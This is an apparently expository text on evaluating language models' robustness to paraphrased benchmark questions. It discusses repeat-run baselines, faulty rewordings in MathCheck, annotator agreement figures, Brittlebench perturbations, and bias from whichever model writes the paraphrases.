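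GPT-4o answered 39 of the 50 questions with an objective answer correctly both before and after relabelling. Eleven of its answers changed, five from right to wrong, five from wrong to right and one between two wrong options. Four answers changed on the unchanged repeat, so relabelling changed 7 more answers out of 50, or 14 percentage points. An exact paired test gives a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.12, depending on how many questions changed in both comparisons. So this one case, which the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, is weak evidence by itself.

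The pooled results are stronger. Across ten model versions at a requested temperature of zero, reordering the options changed 113 of 500 answers and an exact repeat changed 26, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Since 5% of answers changed on an exact repeat, requesting a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee stable answers. In thirteen other versions, where the requests didn't specify a temperature, reordering changed 2 of 645 answers and an exact repeat changed 1. The two groups contain different models, so this doesn't show that leaving out the temperature makes answers stable.

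Rerunning an unchanged prompt can't show whether a model reacts to the meaning of an edit or to any edit at all. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender and to 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence, so the first figure alone isn't good evidence of gender bias. In a test of robustness to paraphrase, a changed answer counts whether a particular word caused it or any edit would have. But an evaluator who wants to claim that one style of rewording is especially harmful needs to compare it with a second rewording that alters a similar number of words.

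### When a low excess is misleading

A noisy model's excess change can be low even if the model is sensitive to wording, because it has few stable answers for a rewording to disturb. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 50% of the time in the benchmark wording and 90% of the time in a rewording. Two answers to the benchmark wording differ in correctness half the time, and so do one answer to the benchmark wording and one to the rewording. The excess is therefore zero, although the rewording raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points.

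Repeating the rewording as well solves this problem. Two answers to the rewording differ 18% of the time, so the average of the two repeat rates is 34%. The excess is then 50 − 34 = 16 points, or 0.4², as the formula above predicts. But the excess still tends to be smaller for a noisy model, because a rewording that takes a stable model from always succeeding to always failing may only move a noisy one from 60% success to 40%.

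In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) compared rewording with rerunning for language models that grade other models' output. They sent each item twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one. When rating the coherence of summaries, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same rating under both instructions at similar rates, 73.6% and 72.0% of the time. When the instruction was repeated unchanged, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with itself 91.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 74.2%. Agreement was therefore lower with rewording than with repetition by 18.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7 (95% interval 12.8 to 23.6) and by 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (95% interval −3.2 to 7.6).

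These results don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro is more robust to rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any excess when a model agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. They set this limit after a pilot in which a wrong decoding setting lowered self-agreement to 86.4% and hid the whole effect of rewording. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but the evaluator should at least report the repeat rate next to the excess and run both models at the least noisy settings possible. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that averaging reduces this kind of noise, so if one model stays noisy, collecting several answers per wording gives a better estimate of its chance of success.

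### Matching the repeats to the measure

When a measure counts a question as failed if any rewording fails, the number of unchanged repeats must match the number of rewordings. The conditional flip rate with four rewordings gives a model four chances to fail, so the evaluator should compare it with four repeats. The model in the earlier table has a 90% chance of success however the question is worded, so one repeat would give a rate of 10% and four rewordings would give 34%. Subtracting the first rate from the second would show an excess of 24 points, even though rewording has no effect on this model. Alternatively, the evaluator can run only one repeat, count changes separately for each rewording, average them over the rewordings of a question, and subtract the change on the repeat.

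Repeats also remove part of the bias from lucky successes. A model that guessed correctly on the benchmark wording may well fail an unchanged repeat too, so the guess raises the failure rate on repeats as well as on paraphrases. Repeats don't help with narrow successes, where a model at temperature zero may answer correctly every time it sees the benchmark wording but fail after almost any edit.

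The evaluator should mix the repeats in with the rewordings rather than send them on another day, when the server load and sometimes the software may have changed. They should also make sure no cache returns the stored first answer, which would make a model look perfectly stable.

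## Rewordings that change the question

A model that changes its answer after a question is reworded may be right, because the rewording may have changed the question's meaning. The scorer still marks the answer against the original key, so a faulty rewording looks like a failure of robustness. Rerunning the model won't reveal the problem, since the model can give the same justified answer every time. Adding more questions doesn't help either if their rewordings are just as faulty.

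### Four rewordings in MathCheck

MathCheck is a benchmark of school mathematics problems based on GSM8K. In *Is Your Model Really a Good Math Reasoner?* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reword each of 129 problems, and three graduate students checked whether the mathematical logic was intact. They passed 120 rewordings (93%) and corrected the other nine. The paper calls the resulting dataset "entirely accurate".

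Thomas and Thomas later tested four models on the original and reworded problems. They flagged a rewording as faulty if all four models solved the original and at least three missed the rewording. Four of the 129 rewordings (3.1%) met this criterion. The table shows how many problems each model solved in both wordings, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | All 129 problems | Without the four flagged |
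|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 (95.3%), 1st | 123 of 125 (98.4%), 1st |
| GPT-4o | 122 (94.6%), 2nd | 119 of 125 (95.2%), 4th |
| Claude Haiku | 121 (93.8%), 3rd | 121 of 125 (96.8%), 2nd |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 (93.0%), 4th | 120 of 125 (96.0%), 3rd |

GPT-4o had matched the answer key on three of the four flagged rewordings, and the other models had missed all four. Removing the four rewordings therefore took three successes from GPT-4o and none from the others. Neighbouring models were only one problem apart, so GPT-4o fell from second to fourth. Neither ranking is statistically reliable, but the case shows that a few rewordings can reorder models that are nearly tied.

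It is also uncertain whether all four rewordings were faulty. Thomas and Thomas describe two of them. In one, a daily time of 0.5 hours became 30 minutes, and the models calculated 10 × 30 × 7 = 2,100 instead of 10 × 0.5 × 7 = 35. If the rewording still gave the rate per hour, it was valid and the models failed to convert the units. In the other, three models gave the full distance of a throw, 1,200 feet, instead of the 200 feet by which it exceeded a certain range. GPT-4o gave the expected answer. Thomas and Thomas blame the wordy phrasing, but GPT-4o may have interpreted the question better than the other models did. In that case, the audit penalised it for solving a hard but valid problem.

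Thomas and Thomas also read 40 of the rewordings and found four faults, all different from the four that the models' answers had flagged. If those 40 are typical, about 10% of the rewordings are faulty, with a 95% interval of 4% to 23%. MathCheck therefore probably contained more faults than the automatic audit found, even though three people had checked the logic.

### How the meaning changes

The theorems that Thomas and Thomas used have exact statements, so the errors in their rewordings are easy to see. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings under an instruction to preserve the logical content and truth value.

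- **A one-way claim becomes "if and only if".** If a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. GPT-4o's version was "a number divides the sum of two numbers exactly when it divides each". That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1.
- **A passive reverses a relation.** The theorem says that zero divides a number only if that number is zero. The rewording says that a number "is divided by zero" only if it is zero, which turns a statement about divisors into one about dividing by zero.
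- **A condition disappears.** The square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number, provided the number belongs to an ordered system such as the real numbers. The rewording mentioned only "a number". For the imaginary number *i*, the two squares are 1 and −1.

Some types of rewording change the question much more often than others. Among 15 audited rewordings that changed a logical connective, 7 (47%) wrongly turned a one-way claim into "if and only if". With so few items, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Across all types, Thomas and Thomas flagged 11 of 316 rewordings (3.5%), but an appendix describes only five as confirmed and the other six as borderline.

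Rewording can change the meaning of word problems in similar ways. In one MathCheck problem, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than 4 times Grace's weight, or 498 pounds. The rewording has "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight of Grace", which Thomas and Thomas read as 998 pounds. Another rewording changes "four times as old" to "four times more than". Read strictly, that means five times as old, but many people would understand it as four times.

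Sometimes two wordings are equivalent and the answer key is questionable for both. One item is the theorem that the square root of any real number is at least zero. This is true in the proof-checking program Lean, which defines the square root of a negative number as zero. Claude Sonnet answered FALSE to one wording, and Thomas and Thomas attribute this to the order of the comparison. But in ordinary mathematics a negative number has no real square root, so FALSE is a defensible answer. Sonnet failed 16.7% of the rewordings that reversed a comparison, or 2 of 12, so this item accounts for half of those failures.

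### How small error rates accumulate

Suppose each rewording has a probability *e* of being faulty, independently of the others. With *k* rewordings, the share of questions with at least one faulty rewording is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*k*.

| Faulty rewordings | 4 per question | 7 per question | 10 per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| 3% | 11% | 19% | 26% |
| 5% | 19% | 30% | 40% |

If 3% of rewordings are faulty and each question has seven, about 19% of questions will have at least one faulty rewording. The share will be lower if the faults are concentrated in questions that are hard to rephrase.

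Rewordings that change the question most distort measures that require success on every wording. If a model answers 3% of rewordings differently because they ask something different, its average accuracy on rewordings falls by at most 3 points, but the share of questions it answers correctly in every wording could fall by up to 19 points. More rewordings give a better picture of how a model handles different phrasings, but each one adds another chance of changing the question, so checking must get stricter as the number grows.

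### Why the errors don't cancel out

Giving two models the same faulty rewordings may not make the comparison fair, because one model may answer the literal text while the other answers the intended question.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with seven rewordings each, and 19 of the questions have one rewording that changes the correct answer. Model J always correctly answers each question as worded, while model K always gives the correct answer to the original question. Scored against the original answers, J has an all-correct share of 81% and K has 100%. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the faulty rewordings, and J looks less robust because it answered them correctly. A larger test with the same proportion of faulty rewordings would make this false difference look more certain.

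This happened with the rewording about divisors of a sum. Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3 correctly answered FALSE but were marked wrong. Thomas and Thomas don't list GPT-4o among the models that answered FALSE, so it presumably accepted the false statement and received credit. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each failed 22.2% (4 of 18) of the connective rewordings. Seven of those 18 were false statements, so each model must have accepted at least three of them as true.

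The problem about Alex's weight is similar. By Thomas and Thomas's reading, its fault changes the correct answer from 498 to 998. Their audit missed the fault because the models still answered 498. The models may have worked out the intended meaning from the garbled sentence or remembered the GSM8K original. Thomas and Thomas say instead that the audit missed the fault because it detects only faults that change the correct answer, but by their own reading this one does.

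Guessing what a user meant by a confused sentence can help them, but it is a different ability from giving the same answer to equivalent questions. A test of robustness to paraphrase shouldn't mix the two.

### What the agreement figures measure

Papers often support their rewordings with a high agreement figure, but these figures measure different things. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure, 99.8%, for a study of many kinds of perturbation.

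| Study | Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Faghih and colleagues, July 2026 | 92.4% on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 98.0% on TruthfulQA | Human judgements of about 1,250 pairs with the automatic filter's decisions |
| Faghih and colleagues, October 2026 | 97.7% on GSM8K, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 98.0% on TruthfulQA | Human judgements of 1,072 pairs with a stricter filter's decisions |
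| Romanou and colleagues | 99.8% | Share of 2,400 altered questions that GPT-5 judged to have kept their crucial information |
| Thomas and Thomas | Kappa of 0.47 | Two human annotators with each other, on 30 rewordings |

In the October study, Faghih and colleagues asked people to judge rewordings that the filter had accepted. The percentage is therefore the share of accepted rewordings that a person also accepted, and an annotator who said yes to everything would agree 100% of the time. The percentage doesn't measure how well people agree with each other, as the paper notes, or how many valid rewordings the filter rejected. The SimpleQA and TruthfulQA figures and pair counts are identical in both papers, although the judging models changed. The October paper probably reused the July annotations, so these figures aren't separate evidence for the new filter. Neither paper reports human checks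 for MMLU or the tool-calling benchmark.

Even the difference between 92.4% and 97.7% agreement on GSM8K matters. If every disagreement were a faulty rewording, about 42% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording among seven at 92.4% agreement, compared with 15% at 97.7%. For comparison, the median headline score on GSM8K in the October study was 16 points above the median all-correct share. Many disagreements are probably borderline cases that don't affect any answer, but 97.7% agreement doesn't by itself rule out a substantial effect from faulty rewordings.

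The 99.8% from Romanou and colleagues is the share of questions that GPT-5 judged to have kept their crucial information after edits that added typos, deleted common words, and merged or split words. None of these edits is a paraphrase. GPT-5 found that only 5 of 2,400 questions had lost crucial information, but experts who checked a sample agreed with its judgements 94% of the time. Unless that sample was unusual, GPT-5 reported almost no faults in it, so the experts must have reported faults in about 6% of the questions, many more than GPT-5 did.

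Romanou and colleagues assessed paraphrases separately, on a five-point quality scale, and about 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5. But a fluent paraphrase can get a high rating and still change the correct answer to the question. GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, also rated them.

Kappa, the measure that Thomas and Thomas report, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

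If both annotators called about a quarter of the rewordings faulty, a kappa of 0.47 would mean that they disagreed on about 6 of the 30. They settled the disagreements by discussion. The kappa shows that two people can read the same mathematical rewording differently. It doesn't measure what share of the rewordings was valid, so it can't be compared with the percentages in the other studies.

### Language models and formal checks

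Using a language model as a judge is cheap, but which rewordings are accepted as equivalent depends on the model. In the July study, Faghih and colleagues first used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the GSM8K rewordings and to check them. They then tried adding either GPT-5 or GPT-5.4-mini as a second judge, with the same instruction. The average number of rewordings per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 (about 14%) with GPT-5, and to 4.37 (about 48%) with GPT-5.4-mini.

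Faghih and colleagues conclude that stricter filtering leaves their findings unchanged. The broad pattern did hold, but filtering affected some models more than others. The table shows how often the grade on the benchmark wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings.

| Model | GPT-4.1-mini as judge | GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
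| Qwen-3 14B | 3.29% | 2.82% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.12% | 2.91% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

The rate for GPT-4.1-Mini halved, while the rate for the weakest model hardly changed. A plausible reason is that strong models make few mistakes of their own, so faulty rewordings cause a larger share of their apparent failures. The gap between Qwen-3 14B and 32B shrank from 0.83 points to 0.09, or from about eight questions to one. The stricter filter also left fewer wordings per question, which may explain part of the change. Still, faulty rewordings are a bigger concern when comparing two strong models than when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

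Faghih and colleagues also used a two-way entailment test, in which a classifier had to find, with a score above 0.75, that each wording implied the other. In principle, the test should catch a one-way claim that has become "if and only if", or a dropped condition, because in both cases the stronger claim implies the weaker one but not the reverse. In practice, it depends on how well the classifier handles the subject, and neither of their papers reports how many faults this step caught on its own.

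Symbolic algebra is more reliable where it applies. A program can confirm that two formulas are equal, but someone first has to translate the sentences into formulas correctly. For example, Lean can prove that five times an age differs from four times an age, but it can't determine what "four times more than" means in English. Thomas and Thomas used algebra software for some types of rewording. They relied on fixed templates for the other types in the group that included changes of connective, and the connective rewordings were the worst.

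Human experts also miss rewordings that change the question. An expert was supposed to check every rewording that replaced a term with its definition. One of these asked whether *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* in a structure, but left out the part of the definition that says the order of addition doesn't matter, so the equation no longer had to hold. All the models correctly answered FALSE to the reworded question.

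### Removing rewordings that most models fail

The audit that flagged the four MathCheck rewordings costs less than $10 and needs no separate judge of equivalence. For their own theorems, Thomas and Thomas flagged a rewording if at least six of nine models passed the original but failed the rewording.

A test of the method used ten sets of university mathematics statements, each with a correct rewording and most with a deliberately wrong one. The audit caught all eight errors that made the answer key wrong and flagged none of the correct rewordings. With only eight errors, though, the true detection rate could be as low as about 63%. The audit missed another error because the original and the faulty rewording were both false, so the key remained correct. Such an error may not affect the score on a true-or-false question, but the model is answering a different question.

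A larger problem is that a valid rewording can be hard enough that most models fail it. The table shows how often this would happen if the models failed independently of each other.

| Chance that a model fails the valid rewording | At least 6 of 9 models fail | At least 3 of 4 models fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | less than 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 8% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% |

On an easy benchmark, the audit would rarely flag a valid rewording. But on a harder set of 100 theorems, Thomas and Thomas found failure rates of 28% to 35% for every type of rewording. They acknowledge that models tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance of a false alarm is probably higher than the table's figures. Those shared mistakes may be the sensitivity to wording that the experiment is meant to measure.

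The result also depends on which models are on the panel. Under the three-out-of-four rule, at most one model can have matched the key on a removed rewording. Removing the rewording never changes the gaps among the models that missed it, but always lowers the score of a model that matched it relative to the others. This correction is appropriate only if the rewording was faulty rather than merely hard.

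The exclusions also affected the comparison between DeepSeek V3 and Haiku on the original 50 theorems. They cut the number of theorems with at least one failure from 9 to 2 for DeepSeek V3, but only from 25 to about 21 for Haiku. Both models had been on the panel that decided what to remove. DeepSeek V3 did better either way, but the size of its lead depends heavily on whether the exclusions were justified.

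### A check that doesn't use the tested models' answers

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by checking the rewordings before either tested model has answered them.

1. Write down what makes a rewording valid. It must have the same correct answer as the original, keep every condition, add none, and have only one reasonable reading.
2. Filter the candidates automatically, using algebra or an entailment test where suitable and at least two language models as judges. Neither judge should be a model under test or the model that wrote the rewordings.
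3. Have two people who know the subject solve each remaining rewording without seeing the answer key, then compare it with the original. They should work separately, and the evaluator should report how often they agreed before any discussion.
4. Mix in some deliberately faulty rewordings to measure how many faults the reviewers miss.
5. Replace or remove the rejected rewordings, fix the final set, and only then run the two models.

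We can roughly estimate how many faulty rewordings the reviewers miss from the share of planted faults they catch. If they catch 90% of the planted faults and reject 5% of the real rewordings, all of them faulty, then about 0.6% of the accepted rewordings are still faulty. With seven rewordings per question, about 4% of questions would have at least one faulty rewording. This assumes that the planted faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

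The models' answers may still reveal a faulty rewording that everyone missed. The evaluator can send suspicious rewordings back to the reviewers, mixed with a similar number that caused no trouble, without showing the reviewers any model's answers. Reviewing only the failures would miss cases like Alex's weight, where the models matched the key although the rewording had changed the question. If the reviewers reject a rewording, the evaluator removes it for both models.

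The report should give both models' results on the set of rewordings fixed before the run, and again without the rewordings excluded later. It should list each excluded rewording and the reason for removing it. If one model leads only after the exclusions, its lead depends on a few judgements about whether a rewording changed the question, so the evaluator should test both models on new rewordings before calling that model more robust.

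## Which rewordings are used and who chooses them

The choice of rewordings can determine which of two models looks more robust, even if every rewording keeps the meaning of its question. One model may make more errors with unfamiliar synonyms and the other with unusual word order, so the result depends on how many rewordings of each kind the evaluator includes. It can also depend on who wrote them and whether anyone picked them for being difficult.

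### Four ways to alter the same questions

Romanou and colleagues altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave them to six open-weight and two commercial models. Their test suite, Brittlebench, has four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes introduce typos, drop common words, insert extra spaces, or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
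- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, changes the sentence structure, or rewrites the question freely. GPT-4o wrote these versions.

For each group of edits, the paper reports the largest drop in accuracy that any one edit caused. The table also gives the average drop across the group, calculated from the published scores.

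| Points lost | Claude Opus 4.5, worst edit | GPT-5, worst edit | Claude Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level (6 edits) | 6.49 | 9.32 | 3.22 | 5.53 |
| Padding (3 edits) | 1.87 | 0.77 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation (3 edits) | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.04 | 4.28 |
| Paraphrasing (3 edits) | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.13 | 5.01 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. By the worst-edit figures, it lost about 15 times as many points as Claude under paraphrasing, but only 1.4 times as many under word-level changes. The two models started with different scores on the unaltered questions, 78.6% for Claude and 74.0% for GPT-5.

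The worst-edit figures for word-level changes also compare different edits. Claude lost most, 6.5 points, when random runs of spaces broke up the text, and GPT-5 lost most, 9.3 points, from typos. GPT-5 lost 4.5 points from the extra spaces and Claude lost 4.3 from typos, so which model loses less depends on the edit, even among word-level changes. The strength of an edit matters too. The typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelled, a far higher rate than in most real messages.

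The worst edit in a group may also look harmful by chance. Suppose none of the edits in a group has any effect, and each measured drop has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The largest drop would still average 0.85 points in a group of three edits and 1.27 points in a group of six, so larger groups look more harmful. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the drop for every edit or the group's average. To study the worst case, they can find the worst edit on half the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

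Another reason to doubt GPT-5's drop under paraphrasing is that the model lost 3.7 points when the researchers merely put spaces around punctuation marks. Claude lost 0.2 points from the same edit, and five of the six open-weight models lost no more than 0.25. Ten of the twelve edits other than padding lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. Such a uniform loss suggests that some setting differed between the run on unaltered questions and these runs. If we use the run with spaced punctuation as the reference, the three kinds of paraphrase lower GPT-5's score by only 0.9 to 2.0 points. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether a setting differed, but the researchers could have found out by rerunning the unaltered questions alongside the paraphrases.

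Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B are a better example of a tie, with average scores of 78.6% and 78.5%. Their worst drops under paraphrasing were also similar, at 0.4 and 0.6 points. But putting quotation marks around the text lowered Claude's score by 1.9 points and Qwen3-8B's by 16.5. Averaged over the four groups, the worst drops are 2.6 points for Claude and 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Without the padding group, which includes the quotation marks, they are 2.8 and 3.4. Most of the apparent difference in overall robustness therefore comes from the effect of quotation marks, which is weak evidence of how either model handles paraphrases.

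### Rankings that change in 63% of cases

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This figure covers only the six open-weight models and counts any change in their order. If each of the five neighbouring pairs in the ranking had an 18% chance of swapping places, independently of the others, the ranking would change in 1 − 0.82⁵ = 63% of cases. The figure is therefore compatible with most pairs keeping their order most of the time.

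Some of these swaps probably had little to do with the edits. Spacing out punctuation hardly affected most models' average scores, yet the rank correlation between the original and altered rankings averaged only 0.91. In a ranking of six, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94. Models with close scores on a benchmark can easily change places because of random variation between runs, and the study ran each version only once. Without knowing how often the ranking changes when the questions stay the same, we can't tell how much of the 63% is due to the edits.

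When the prompt contained no worked examples, padding with quotation marks or line breaks changed the ranking much more than paraphrasing did. The correlation averaged 0.84 to 0.89 for the three kinds of paraphrase, compared with 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks.

### How much of the variation comes from the wording

Brittlebench also splits the variation in a model's marks into a question component and a prompt component. As before, *a(i)* is the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly, and *P* is the average of *a(i)* over all questions. Because every mark is either 0 or 1, the total variance is *P*(1 − *P*), and

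*P*(1 − *P*) = variance of *a(i)* between questions + average of *a(i)*(1 − *a(i)*).

The first term is large if some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large if the model gets the same question right in some wordings and wrong in others. Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the second term's share of the total. In the earlier example with ten questions, Model A got each question right in every wording or wrong in every wording, so it would score 0%. Model B answered four of the five wordings of every question correctly and would score 100%, although both models had the same accuracy.

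The brittleness score was about 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. These figures are upper bounds on the effect of the edits, because each version was run only once and random variation between runs therefore also counts towards the prompt component. For example, the earlier model with a 90% chance of success however a question is worded would have an average brittleness score of about 94% with 16 versions per question.

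Guessing can raise the score in the same way. On MMLU and GPQA, more than half of the variance fell within questions. The paper suggests that models now have similar mastery of these tests and so differ mainly in robustness. This explanation is less convincing for GPQA, whose questions are hard enough that weaker models may often be guessing.

The brittleness score also depends on the choice of edits, since harsher edits raise the prompt component. It is therefore only comparable between models tested on the same edits. For two models with the same paraphrase accuracy on the same number of versions, the score adds no information beyond Reliable@2, the chance of answering two randomly chosen wordings correctly. The prompt component is *P* minus the average of *a(i)*², so the model with the lower brittleness score always has the higher Reliable@2.

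### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared how changes of vocabulary and changes of sentence structure affect 23 models. Llama-3.3-70B produced one version of each benchmark by replacing words with synonyms. For the other version, a grammar program found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as from active to passive, and Llama made the change.

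| Average loss | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage, partial credit) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (clinical questions, scored out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of grammar. However, the two versions didn't alter the questions equally, because the grammatical changes applied only to sentences that met the rules. Any question left unchanged would reduce the average loss in performance.

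The synonyms also replaced technical terms in the answer options, despite an instruction to preserve them. In a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". Even a student who knew Maslow's theory might hesitate over these options. On SQuAD, where Llama had to leave the answer in the passage untouched, synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than grammatical changes did. This makes it plausible that the altered answer options caused the large loss on MMLU, but doesn't prove it, because SQuAD is a different task.

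Brittlebench, which uses paraphrases written by GPT-4o, found the opposite. Seven of the eight models were less accurate on the version with altered sentence structure than on the one with altered vocabulary, though most of the differences were under a point. Whether synonyms are harder than grammatical changes therefore seems to depend on how the paraphrases are made, and two studies aren't comparable just because both label their changes "lexical".

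The two kinds of change can also lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models. The table shows three pairs that scored similarly on the original questions in the study by Kostić and colleagues.

| Pair | Benchmark | Original score | Points lost, synonyms | Points lost, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano / GPT-4.1-Nano | MMLU | 69.6 / 69.9 | 10.2 / 7.8 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 63.5 / 62.8 | 8.6 / 8.1 | 0.3 / 2.3 |
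| Ministral-8B / Gemma-3-4B | SQuAD (exact match) | 79.9 / 78.8 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 0.6 / 3.6 |

A test with only synonyms would separate the first pair but show little or no difference in the other two pairs, while a test with only grammatical changes would do the reverse.

The first pair provides the strongest evidence. The MMLU test had 15,858 questions, so even if a quarter of each model's answers had changed between right and wrong, the 2.4-point gap would be about 4.3 standard errors. Comparing every pair of the 23 models on both kinds of change gives 506 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a gap of about 3.9 standard errors. Under the same assumption about changed answers, the second pair's 2-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors, just below that threshold. The SQuAD sample had only 1,000 questions. If about 100 of each model's answers changed, the third pair's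 3-point gap would be about 2.1 standard errors, which is weak evidence for a pair picked from a large table.

### Weights that decide the winner

In Thomas and Thomas's study of reworded theorems, whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet failed more often appeared to depend on the type of rewording. Of the 12 rewordings that reversed a comparison, GPT-4o failed none and Sonnet failed 2 (16.7%), one of them on the theorem with the questionable answer key. Of the 50 that replaced a term with its definition, GPT-4o failed 5 (10%) and Sonnet failed 3 (6%).

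Neither difference is close to significant. In the larger set of theorems, Sonnet failed on 2 of 24 comparisons (8.3%), so the added items apparently produced no new failures. The reversal may well be due to chance.

The counts still show how weights affect the result. If we pool the 62 items, the models tie at five failures each. If we give the two kinds of rewording equal weight, the average failure rate is 5% for GPT-4o and 11.3% for Sonnet. GPT-4o has the lower average whenever comparisons get more than about 19% of the weight, and Sonnet does whenever they get less.

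No model in the study was best on all eight kinds of rewording, so, as Thomas and Thomas point out, choosing which kinds to include implicitly fixes the ranking. Pooling the items is still a choice, because it weights each kind by its number of items, which here depended on how many theorems happened to contain a comparison.

### Who writes the rewordings

Most recent studies have a language model write the rewordings because it is cheap. In Brittlebench, GPT-4o's paraphrases barely lowered most models' accuracy, and without worked examples in the prompt, they raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43.5% to between 45.3% and 46.7%. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may standardise the language and so make questions easier, or that models may do better on text written by models. Either way, GPT-4o's paraphrases could understate the difficulty that people's own phrasing causes.

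Two models given the same instruction can produce rewordings of very different difficulty. For *RoParQ*, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each reworded a large set of multiple-choice questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 59.7% of the original mathematics questions correctly, compared with 58.2% in Claude's wording (a drop of 1.5 points) and 53.8% in Gemini's (a drop of 5.9 points). With more than 18,000 questions, each in eight orders of the answer options, the difference between the two drops is far too large to be sampling error. Gemini's wordings may have been harder, or more of them may have been faulty.

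Rewordings bias a comparison if their writer's style suits one model better than the other. Harder rewordings don't, as long as they are equally hard for both. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in *Silencer* by having each of seven models paraphrase human-written questions. They divided each model's accuracy by the group's average accuracy, and found that this ratio was higher on the model's own paraphrases than on the original questions, by an average of 0.0205 in mathematics and 0.0061 in language understanding. If the group's average accuracy is 70%, these advantages are about 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points. Both are small, but 1.4 points could decide a comparison between nearly tied models.

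Larger effects appear when models write entire tests. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* that translation tests favoured the model that had written the source texts, even when it was instructed to vary them. When the model also graded the translations, the bias was strong enough that each model ranked itself first. These results probably overstate the risk for a paraphrase experiment, because paraphrasing gives a model less freedom than writing new texts and the benchmark's answer key removes the grading bias.

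In *RoParQ*, the two models that wrote the paraphrases were also among the ten models tested. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had the most consistent accuracy across wordings in both general knowledge and mathematics. It was also one of the most accurate models, so we can't tell how much being tested on its own wordings helped.

Navarro Carranza avoided this problem by having Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B answer only each other's rewordings, but this meant the two models took different tests. Mistral's score fell more than Qwen's on the easier science questions, which could mean that Mistral is less robust or that Qwen writes harder paraphrases.

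To separate the two explanations, both models must answer the rewordings of both writers. The evaluator can then calculate

writer effect on the comparison = (A − B on writer 1's rewordings) − (A − B on writer 2's rewordings),

where A and B are the two models' accuracies. If the result is near zero, the choice between these writers doesn't affect the comparison, even if one of them writes harder rewordings. This is a difference between two gaps, so if their errors are independent and equally large, its standard error is about 1.4 times that of either gap. A small experiment may therefore miss a writer effect that matters.

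### Keeping the questions on which one model wavers

Many questions get the same result however they are worded, so removing them seems like an efficient way to study robustness. *RoParQ* filtered its questions with Llama-3.1-8B, which answered three wordings of each question, each with the answer options in eight orders. A wording passed if the model was right in all eight orders, and *RoParQ* kept a question only if one or two of its three wordings passed. About a third of the 31,610 questions met this condition.

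The final dataset therefore contains only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was inconsistent. To see how this affects a comparison, suppose that two equally robust models are each inconsistent on 10% of questions, independently of each other. If we keep only the questions on which the first model is inconsistent, it will be inconsistent on 100% of those that remain and the second model on 10%.

In the published results, Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of the ten models in both subjects. In general knowledge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the three wordings averaged about 22 percentage points. The figure for Mistral-7B was about 16, although Mistral-7B was less accurate overall (69.7%, compared with 78.1% for Llama-3.1-8B). Because of the filter, these results aren't evidence that Llama-3.1-8B is less robust than Mistral-7B.

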